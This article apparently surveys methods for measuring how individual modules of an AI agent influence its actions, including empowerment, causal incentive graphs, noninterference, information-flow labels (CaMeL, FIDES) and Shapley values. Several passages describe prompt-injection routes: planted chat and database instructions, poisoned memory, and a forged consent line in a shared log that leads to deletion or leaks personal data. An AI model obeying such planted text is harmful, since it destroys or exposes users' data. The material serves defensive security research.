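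They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

Empowerment = max I(A<sub>t</sub><sup>n</sup>; S<sub>t+n</sub>)

Here A<sub>t</sub><sup>n</sup> is the sequence of n actions that starts at time t, S<sub>t+n</sub> is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions. The measure describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

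In an experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent's influence, measured as empowerment, depended on its position and the moves it was allowed. The agent moved on a grid and had a sensor that showed the rough direction of a signal source. The sensor had 16 possible readings, so empowerment could not exceed 4 bits. The researchers searched for the set of moves that would give the agent the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, the best sets reached the full 4 bits. Twenty cells away, they reached only 2.81 bits because the agent could not travel far enough to see the source from the other side. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from all six starting points they tried.

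The original definition needs one important change before it can be used to map module influence, because it counts only effects that the agent can sense. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of both control and the ability to sense that control. An email planner that never learns what happened to its requests would therefore have zero empowerment, even though it could still cause mail to be deleted. For the map, the channel should run from the module's output to the agent's behaviour, whether or not the module can observe the result.

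The 2005 formula also assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes Capdepuy's 2011 extension to agents that respond to feedback as they act. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a similar version and reports the result in bits for a whole window of time. This suits a planner that sees whether its last request succeeded before choosing the next one. Extending the measure to several agents that influence one another is harder, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the single-agent formula does not carry over directly. A map of single modules avoids this problem by holding the other modules fixed, but that simplification isn't available for joint ranges.

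### Empowerment in language model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner developed what they describe as the first empowerment estimator for agents that work in text. Their method converts observations and actions into lists of numbers and trains networks to recognise which later observations follow from the present one. It computes one score from the present observation alone and another from the present observation and the agent's action. The difference between them estimates how much the action affected what came next.

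Effective empowerment measures an agent's influence averaged over the actions it takes in practice, whereas capacity measures its influence when it acts in the most influential way. In a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. Giving the agent a memory of its three previous steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. These comparisons come close to measuring a module's influence, although each score describes the whole agent.

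Song and colleagues also changed a simulated shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094, with the negative sign attributed to their approximation. Nobody had programmed the estimator to treat logging in as important, so it could help a monitor detect when an agent gains access to something, even if that step wasn't listed in advance.

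Unsuccessful behavior can also raise the measure. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one Qwen model left for outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment but not its success. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models invented a variety of invalid tool calls, received a variety of error messages, and scored higher on empowerment than the larger models.

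A more serious limitation for safety is that effective empowerment cannot show what a module might do after an attack. A planner that always asks to archive scores zero because its action never varies, but the planner's capacity is still 2 bits if the checker approves everything. Song and colleagues did calculate the theoretical maximum for their small games, and the agents used a smaller share of it as the games gained boxes or disks.

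### What has to be fixed first

The planner's range of three acts when the checker blocks deletion depends on several choices, the most important being which replacements to allow for each module. The count of three assumes that a new planner can only pass the checker one of four words. If the new planner could contain any code, it could log in to the mail server directly and delete messages without going through the checker. If a new executor could do anything its permissions allow, it could forward messages as well as delete them. Every module's range would then look almost unlimited, and the map would no longer distinguish between modules.

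Studies of language models face the same problem. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model has some chance of producing any meaningful sentence. It argues that whether a user can steer the model to a particular meaning becomes a non-trivial question once the user can write part of a sentence and has limited time, such as a working day. *What's the Magic Word* (2023) excludes the trivial case in which the input forces the model to give the desired output, and limits the length of the prompt.

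The limits, such as which kinds of prompt are allowed, can change a module's range considerably. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at different levels of formality and corrected them for up to five turns. When the opening request contained no examples, none of the models could reliably reach the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

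The other modules must also stay fixed, which is difficult when several modules are passages in one prompt. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) describes a test of this on an agent that scores job descriptions. One version adds an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes and checks whether the job scores shift. If they do, an experimenter cannot change one module's text and assume the others will work as before.

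A module's range of influence also depends on which starting contexts are counted. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a set of outputs that are reachable from at least a chosen fraction of starting contexts. A user needs this set to control a model reliably. A safety map also needs to include actions that are reachable from very few contexts, such as a deletion that is possible from only one in a thousand.

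Nobody can try every situation, so an experimenter usually has to sample. For a system with N possible outcomes, Cheng and colleagues prove that

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

independent samples are enough to find every outcome that has a probability of at least p, with a chance of at most δ of missing one. With four possible acts and δ = 0.05, finding every act that occurs at least once in 100 tries takes 437 samples. Finding those that occur once in 10,000 takes 43,819. The guarantee ignores anything rarer than p, and it applies only to the mix of inputs that the experimenter sampled. An attacker can choose a message that this mix would almost never include.

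Mazzucato and colleagues analyze a program's code, rather than sampling, to calculate an upper limit on an input's influence. The true influence may be lower than this limit but never higher. This approach suits a checker written as a short list of rules better than a planner that is a language model.

A module's range of influence also depends on the number of steps considered. Suppose the mail server permanently removes archived messages after 90 days. If the checker blocks the planner's deletion requests, the planner cannot get rid of a message in one step, but it can do so over 90 days by archiving it. Bits also accumulate over time, so a capacity in bits is meaningless without the period it covers. When the checker approves everything, the planner has 2 bits of capacity for one message and 4 bits for two, since it can choose any of 16 pairs of acts.

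Finally, someone has to decide how to score harm. Deleting an advertisement may do no harm, so the score has to depend on the situation as well as the act. Someone also has to decide whether harms add up. If they do, a planner that cannot delete anything could still score 50 by sending ten unauthorised replies, whereas deleting one important message scores 10.

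## What can the connections between modules show before any test?

Trying every version of a module is feasible for an email assistant with four acts, but not for most real agents. With much less work, a developer can rule out some influence by drawing the connections between modules before running anything.

The drawing is a directed graph. Each module, input and outcome is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first puts out. The email assistant's arrows form a chain:

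message → planner → checker → executor → mailbox

Suppose the executor also writes a line to a log file after each action, and nothing reads the file. One more arrow then runs from the executor to the log, and none leaves it.

A path is a route that follows the arrows. The graph is complete if it has an arrow for every way one node can affect another. In a complete graph, a module with no path to an outcome cannot influence that outcome. We can show this by replacing the module and checking the other nodes in order, each one after everything it reads. If the module has no path to a node, it has no path to anything that node reads, so the node's input stays the same. The node follows the same rule as before and, given the same random draws, produces the same output. The log has no path to what happens to the mail, so corrupting the log cannot change it.

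The argument applies only to graphs without loops, but agents work in loops. The usual remedy is to draw a new copy of every node for each step, so that the executor at one step can affect the planner at the next without creating a loop in the graph.

### When an agent could gain by controlling something

A path shows that a module could affect an outcome, but not whether a module with a goal would have a reason to. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study this in *Agent Incentives* with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a score the agent tries to maximise. A chance node, which they call a structure node, is anything else, such as an incoming message. Arrows into a decision node come from whatever the agent knows when it chooses.

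One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect the clicks. Two tests apply to any variable in such a diagram:

- The agent could benefit from setting the variable, if it were able to, only if a path leads from the variable to the utility node. Before looking for the path, one deletes the arrows from any observation that the diagram shows to be useless for the decision.
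- The agent could have an incentive to use its decision to control the variable only if a path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility node.

The user's original opinions pass the first test but fail the second, because no post can change them. The user's opinions after seeing the posts pass both. The system might therefore promote posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the path through changed opinions.

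To apply the tests to the email assistant, suppose its planner tries to maximise the user's rating of how well the assistant handled a message. The planner's request is the decision and the rating is the utility. The planner can also see the message's font, which is unrelated to what the user wants.

| Variable | Could the planner benefit from setting it? | Can the request affect it? | Possible incentive to control it? |
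|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the message | Yes | No | No |
| Font of the message | No | No | No |
| Checker's rule | Yes | No | No |
| Act that the executor carries out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The planner might do better with a more permissive checker, but it cannot make the checker more permissive. That changes if the developer lets the checker relax its rule whenever the user complains about a blocked request. Today's request can then affect tomorrow's rule and tomorrow's rating through the user's complaint. If the planner's score includes both days' ratings, the planner could gain by making requests that lead to complaints. Everitt and colleagues' results cover one decision at a time, so to apply them here, one would treat tomorrow's planner as a fixed rule.

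Both tests are provably as good as any test based on the graph alone. No system with that graph has the incentive if the path is missing. If the path is present, at least one such system has the incentive, though the system being studied may not.

The tests also assume that the agent makes the best possible choice. A language model might be influenced by the font, which an ideal planner would ignore, and an attacker's message can exploit that. Keeping every arrow is therefore safer when analysing attacks. An analyst can treat the attacker's message as the decision and the harm as the utility, then look for any path between them.

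### Noninterference

The email assistant's graph has a path from the planner to the mailbox, but when the checker blocks deletion, no request from the planner can delete anything. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a property that describes this. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. The users can be programs, so the definition also applies to modules.

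Take any sequence w of commands from all the users, run it, and record what an observer u sees. Then remove every command that came from group G and run the rest. Group G does not interfere with u if, for every possible sequence,

output<sub>u</sub>(w) = output<sub>u</sub>(w without G's commands)

Suppose the observer sees only a list of deleted messages. If the checker blocks deletion, the list is empty with or without the planner's requests, so the planner does not interfere with this observer. The planner can still add drafts, so it does interfere with an observer who sees the whole mailbox.

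A common definition of the property compares two runs that differ in one input. To protect a secret, the public output must stay the same when the secret changes. Protection against tampering requires that changing an untrusted input, such as the text of a stranger's email, leaves a protected output, such as the list of deleted messages, unchanged. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues found differences among the definitions used for a range of formally verified systems, often small ones that complicate what each definition means for security.

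Goguen and Meseguer proposed noninterference partly because tracing every possible flow of information produces many cases that cannot occur. But noninterference must hold in every possible run, so successful runs cannot establish it, although a single failure refutes it. Developers need either a proof or a mechanism that enforces it.

### Information-flow labels

An information-flow label is a tag on a piece of data that records how far to trust it or who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out how labels combine. Anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Before each tool call, the agent's software compares the labels with a policy and blocks the call if it would break the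 policy.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input affected its answer, so the cautious rule is to give the whole answer the most restrictive label of anything the model read. Under this rule, once an ordinary planner reads one email from a stranger, every later request it makes is labeled untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

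Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a plan that CaMeL might run to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but none of the chat, writes a short program. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
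2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the chat messages in a variable, with a label that records their source.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a label that shows it came from the chat.
4. Before sending, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy, a piece of code that allows or denies it.

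Suppose an attacker posts an instruction to delete every message in the channel. The quarantined model cannot call a tool, and the program contains no step that deletes anything. If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the program will try to use it, and only a policy against untrusted recipients will stop the message. That policy would also block Bob's real address, because it too came from the chat.

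CaMeL removes the arrow from untrusted text to the plan in the agent's graph. Untrusted text can still influence the details of each action, within limits set by the policy.

Writing a plan as a program also lets software check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each plan into a graph of its possible steps and test it against rules that cover the whole sequence, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer without approval. If a plan fails, the privileged model receives the offending sequence and tries again. The check treats every loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject some safe plans.

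CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose its steps as it goes. Suppose a user asks it to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES puts the emails in a variable that the planner cannot read. The planner has a quarantined model check for a meeting request and return only true or false. If the result is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

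The emails thus give the planner one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction. A policy can therefore reasonably allow the calendar event, though an attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar by sending a request for it.

### Guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step that the program did not contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. How much protection it gives depends on the program. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told it to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose any of them.

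This guarantee is weaker than noninterference, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels fail to track some secrets. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if the bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable keeps its public label. CaMeL allows the email, and the outsider learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Each failure can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated failures can reveal all of it.

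FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which stops an agent from passing secret data directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it. An observer might still infer something about that data from the tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

Garby and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that every agent written in their small programming language satisfies a form of noninterference. If two runs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer can learn nothing about that data from the results, except possibly from whether the program finishes. The language also lets a program deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, which weakens the protection against tampering but not the protection of secrets.

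### The cost in completed tasks

Most evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner without policy checks. None succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary planner when the checks were on, so the argument for FIDES is that it completes more tasks under them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

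| Type of task | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In every category except travel, FIDES did better than the ordinary planner with checks. On travel, GPT-4o had trouble using the variables, and FIDES's score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model. Costa and colleagues left the restriction to true-or-false answers out of these tests, so the results do not show how well that restriction works.

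*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance in its original evaluation. Later evaluations found a larger drop in task performance. Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other, but with policies on it completed 18 with each. The margins of error are wide because there were only 16 different tasks.

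Their own agent completed 31 to 36 runs, depending on the model, with its checks always on. It resisted the attack in all but two of its 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot settle such a case, because the user has asked the agent to obey untrusted data.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Even without policies, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because a task turned out to need a step that was not in the program.

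They also ran attacks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of that reduction came from two older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every leading model tested. For the best models, CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it than the measured improvement.

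### Connections missing from the diagram

A path in a graph shows that influence is possible, but its strength has to be measured. The path also doesn't show whether changing one module matters only when another module changes too. These limits make the graph less informative, but a missing arrow is a more serious problem because it can make it look proven that a module has no influence when it does.

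Peters-Gill and colleagues found a missing connection in teams of CaMeL agents. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent read the applications from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinator included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent's own guarantee held, but the text lost its label when it passed between agents. The remedy was to send data separately from instructions and have the interpreter enforce the separation. This lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

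Long-term memory and timing can also act as connections, although neither looks like a message. Memory can link tasks that seem unrelated. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes how a document that an agent finds in a web search can corrupt its memory and change its behaviour in another session weeks later. A sender may also learn something about a mailbox from how quickly a reply arrives, and FIDES's guarantee does not cover timing.

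Effects can also return through the outside world. The email assistant's graph has no path from the executor back to the planner, but a reply the executor sends may prompt an answer, which becomes the planner's next input. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users could presumably get information outside the system, but left this possibility out of their model.

### One shared log file

The email assistant's log was harmless because nothing read it. Suppose the planner starts to explain its requests in the log, and the developer then lets the checker read the log so that users don't have to answer the same question twice. The checker now blocks a deletion unless the log records that the user has agreed to delete mail from that sender. The graph gains an arrow from the planner to the log and another from the log to the checker.

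| Influence on the checker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the planner | One word from a list of four | One word, and any text it writes in the log |
| From the sender of a message | Only through the planner's choice of word | Also through text that the planner copies into the log |
| From the executor | None | Through the log, from the next message onwards |

A planner that writes "the user agreed to delete mail from this sender" can now have the message deleted. Its range of influence grows from three acts to four, and its worst-case harm rises from 5 to 10 on the scale used earlier, although the interface between planner and checker still carries one word. If the planner quotes emails in its explanations, an attacker could cause the deletion without taking over the planner, by sending an email that contains the right sentence.

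Goguen and Meseguer's first example of noninterference was also about a file. If the commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with a user, they cannot affect what that user reads from it. The planner does interfere with the checker through the log, because removing the planner's entries can change the checker's decision.

Labels could make the log safer. In Costa and colleagues' model, each tool has a list of the stored data it may read and write. Whatever the tool writes receives the combined label of its inputs and all the stored data it may read. A sentence from a stranger's email would make the log entry untrusted, and the checker could refuse to accept the entry as permission. But this works only if the log is on the tools' lists, and a developer who thinks of it as a debugging aid may well leave it off.

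Drawing the arrows from the modules' permissions is safer than drawing them from the design. If one module can write to a file and another can read it, the graph includes an arrow from the first to the second, whether or not anyone intended the connection. This would catch the log, but it would also add many arrows for connections that are never used. If every module runs under the same account with access to the same disk, every module has a path to every outcome, and the graph rules nothing out until the developer restricts the permissions.

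## How much does replacing one module change the agent?

If a graph leaves a path open from a module to the agent's actions, an experimenter can measure the module's effect by replacing only that module and rerunning the agent on the same tasks. With this one-at-a-time method, an agent with four modules needs only five sets of runs, one for the baseline and one for each replacement.

A clear change in the results shows that the replaced module matters, but a lack of change is harder to explain. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) tested an agent with no language model that divides money among ten simulated assets. One module estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, a second uses that estimate to generate possible future returns, and a third chooses the investments. Replacing the estimate with the true state of the market did not detectably improve the agent's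 returns relative to risk.

The second module was losing most of the information, so this result doesn't show that a better estimate is worthless. Even when it received the true state, the second module reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Results improved when Alzahrani bypassed that module. A later module can hide the effect of changing an earlier one, so Alzahrani records such results as unresolved.

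Duplicate modules cause a similar problem. Suppose the email assistant has two identical checkers that each block deletion. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks deletion. A developer who concluded that both were useless and removed them would let the planner delete mail.

### Testing every combination

The way to catch such cases is to test every combination of old and new modules. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, call their version of this method ShapleyFlow. Their agent has four modules:

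- Planning breaks the task into steps at the start.
- Reasoning works out what to do next at each step.
- Action turns that reasoning into a correctly formatted command.
- Reflection looks for mistakes when something goes wrong, and passes its advice to the reasoning module.

In the baseline, the small model Llama3-8B runs all four modules. The experimenters then upgrade some modules to another model. Each module has two versions, so there are 16 combinations.

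Yang and colleagues tested nine models this way on CapaBench, their benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven areas, including shopping, mathematics and robot coordination. Even the strongest of these models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for deciding how to build an agent today.

The table gives the percentage of 250 algebra problems that the agent solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the upgrade.

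| Upgraded modules | Neither action nor reflection | Reflection | Action | Action and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither planning nor reasoning | 21.6 | 21.6 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
| Planning | 18.4 | 21.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 38.8 | 69.6 | 80.0 |
| Planning and reasoning | 42.0 | 41.6 | 78.0 | 84.4 |

Upgrading planning alone lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, although the paper's text calls this an improvement. With reasoning and action already upgraded, the same change to planning raised the success rate from 69.6% to 78.0%. Planning's effect therefore ranges from −3.2 to +8.4 percentage points, depending on the other modules.

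Upgrading the reflection module changed the agent's score by −0.4 to +10.4 points. It made no difference alone and helped most when the reasoning and action modules were already upgraded. Yang and colleagues suggest that reflection often depends on the action module producing informative results and the reasoning module forming a coherent idea that reflection can correct. The smallest effects may be due to chance, since 3.2 points is eight problems out of 250 and 0.4 points is one.

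### The Shapley value

Planning has eight measured effects, one for each combination of the other three modules. The Shapley value combines them into a single average. The four modules can be upgraded one after another in 24 possible orders, and planning's Shapley value is the average change in success rate from upgrading planning across all of them.

For module i, the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

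Here n is the number of modules, S is a set of modules that does not include i, and |S| is the number of modules in S. The sum runs over every possible S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before module i. The term v(S) is the success rate with the modules in S upgraded, so the second bracket is the effect of also upgrading module i.

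For planning, the eight effects and their weights are as follows.

| Modules already upgraded | Effect of upgrading planning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | 1/4 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 1/12 |
| Action | +4.4 | 1/12 |
| Reflection | −0.4 | 1/12 |
| Reasoning and action | +8.4 | 1/12 |
| Reasoning and reflection | +2.8 | 1/12 |
| Action and reflection | +2.8 | 1/12 |
| All three | +4.4 | 1/4 |

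Multiplying each effect by its weight and adding the results gives about 2.1 points. The same calculation gives 17.7 for reasoning, 39.8 for action and 3.1 for reflection. The four values add up to 62.8 points, exactly the gain from upgrading the whole agent.

The effects of replacing modules one at a time do not add up this way. Upgrading one module in the baseline agent gives a different figure from returning the same module to its baseline version in the fully upgraded agent.

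| Module | Gain from upgrading it alone | Shapley value | Loss from downgrading it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Action | 37.2 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Total | 50.4 | 62.8 | 73.2 |

All three methods agree that action matters most here and reasoning comes second. They disagree about whether planning and reflection are worth upgrading.

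*Compositional RL* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among language models, and lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing. Finally, if two scores are added together, so are each contributor's shares of them. These properties make the Shapley value attractive in many fields, and neuroscientists apply it to brain lesions.

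They are also requirements for dividing credit fairly, which may not be what a developer needs. The two identical checkers would each get half the credit for blocking deletion. That is more informative than the zero each gets when an experimenter removes one at a time, but a developer still couldn't tell from it that either checker alone would be enough to block deletion.

### Interactions between modules

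An interaction is the difference between the effect of changing two modules together and the sum of their separate effects. In the algebra experiment, upgrading planning and action together raised success by 41.6 points. Their separate effects from the baseline add up to 34.0, so the interaction is +7.6 points. Planning seems to help more when the action module can carry out the plan.

For reasoning and action the interaction is −5.6 points, so the gains from the two upgrades partly overlap. Yang and colleagues report that these two modules consistently reinforce each other most strongly in mathematics and theorem proving, but Claude's algebra results do not fit that pattern. The interaction is negative or less than one point regardless of which other modules are upgraded.

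Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because each is calculated from four results, all with some error. In one run of Liu's experiments with five agent components, on questions that required several documents, adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. The interaction was therefore about +0.13. Averaged over ten runs, the same interaction was only about +0.05.

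Liu also found that a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each component explained 92% of the variation in scores among the 32 combinations. It predicted the scores of combinations left out of the calculation better than a formula with an extra term for every pair of components. This is a reason to be cautious about small interactions, though much of the fit probably comes from tool use alone, since combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. A formula can predict overall scores well and still be wrong about whether a component with a smaller effect helps in a particular agent.

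*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured interactions inside an agent that has only one language model. The agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the paper compared it before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. The paper divided the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query and giving the answer. The trained and untrained versions wrote each transcript together, each handling some of the roles. For example, the trained version might reason and answer while the untrained one decided when to search and what to search for.

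Chandradevan and colleagues tested all 16 ways of dividing the roles. They separated the gain due to each role alone from the gain that appeared only when the trained version controlled several roles. In smaller models not previously trained to follow instructions, much of the gain required the trained version to control both reasoning and the decision to search. Better search queries accounted for at most 16% of the gain in every model, so training had mostly improved something other than searching.

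### The effect of the baseline

The algebra results compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama3-8B, and a stronger baseline would leave less to gain. In *Who's the MVP?*, an earlier version of their paper, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline. For each module, they checked whether the same model in each pair still had the higher Shapley value. It did for 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so the reflection ranking was barely stable. The test also ranks models within each module, so even a stable ranking does not show which module matters most.

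Yang and colleagues recommended a mixture of models by choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules solved 86.6% of problems and the mixture solved 83.8%, although Yang and colleagues state that their mixtures consistently achieved the strongest results. Each model's Shapley values came from combinations with Llama3-8B, so they could not measure how well the recommended models would work with one another.

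An experimenter also has to choose between replacing a module and removing it. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) compared the two in teams of GPT-5.4 agents, where each agent is one part of the larger system. In teams with a coordinator, measured importance was concentrated in a few essential roles when agents were removed, one by one or in groups. It was spread more evenly when agents were given a different model. Removal measures how much the team depends on having an agent in a role, while replacement measures how much it depends on the model that fills the role.

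As a shortcut, Lu and colleagues also asked a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they were too optimistic. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

Removing a module can also remove functions that its name doesn't suggest. In Liu's experiments, the tool-use component included the command for submitting an answer, so part of its large Shapley value comes from the agent being able to submit an answer at all, rather than from searching.

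### The cost of testing and the use of sampling

Each additional module doubles the number of combinations. Four modules have 16 combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. An experimenter must run the full set of tasks on each combination, and often repeat the runs because a language model's answers vary.

Removing or replacing one module of the complete agent at a time is often a reasonable substitute for calculating the Shapley value. Lu and colleagues found that the two methods ranked agents similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The simpler method used between about a half and a twelfth as much text from the models. The correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. As with the duplicate checkers, the second agent added nothing once the first was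 present.

Another way to save money is to test only a sample of the combinations. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) does this for an agent's tools. The method runs the agent on one request with all its tools, then repeats the request with each tool removed in turn and with a random sample of the other subsets. It scores each new response by how similar its meaning is to the original response, then uses the scores to estimate each tool's Shapley value. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256.

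That sample is about half of all subsets, so the number of runs still doubles with each added tool. At the same rate, twenty tools would need more than 500,000 runs. Sampling a fixed number of upgrade orders takes far fewer, since 100 orders of twenty modules need at most about 1,900 combinations. However, the estimates are less exact, and the sample can miss a harmful combination that few orders pass through.

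In Horovicz's tests with GPT-4o-mini, the calculator scored highest for an arithmetic question and the stock-price tool for a question about shares. With four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool still scored highest for six of seven requests. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. This last test is not fully independent of the scores, because both use the same measure of similarity.

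### How much is left for the language model

In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) moved jobs out of the language model and into ordinary code, then measured what was left for the model to do.

The agent plays a version of Battleship in which it can fire 40 shots and ask 15 questions, and some of the information it receives is wrong. The first version calculates where the ships probably are and fires at the likeliest square. The second adds planning, which compares possible shots and questions by how much each should narrow down the ships' positions. The third adds rules for changing strategy when predictions keep failing. The fourth can use a small language model instead of those rules to choose the change of strategy. Each version played 54 games.

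| Version of the agent | Turns that used a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 0% | 50.0% |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With planning and reflection rules | 0% | 55.6% |
| With planning, reflection rules and a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |

Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 points without any language model. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two versions overlap slightly, since one ends at 62.9% and the other starts at 61.1%, although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. A gain this large is still unlikely to be chance. Adding the language model at the end reduced the agent's wins by one in 54 games.

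The drop that followed the third version is harder to interpret because it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing one module. The new version also changed how the agent used its questions, so most of the drop occurred even with the reflection rules switched off. The rules themselves helped on some boards and hurt on others, with almost no effect on average.

A language model can contribute a lot to playing Battleship. When GPT-5-mini made every decision without any of this code, it won 77.8% of games, about as many as the version with planning. The code and a capable model can each play well without the other, so whichever is added second will seem to add little. Jung and Son added their layers in only one order, whereas a Shapley value would average each layer's contribution over all orders. Battleship also suits probability calculations, and the language model in the final version was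 small.

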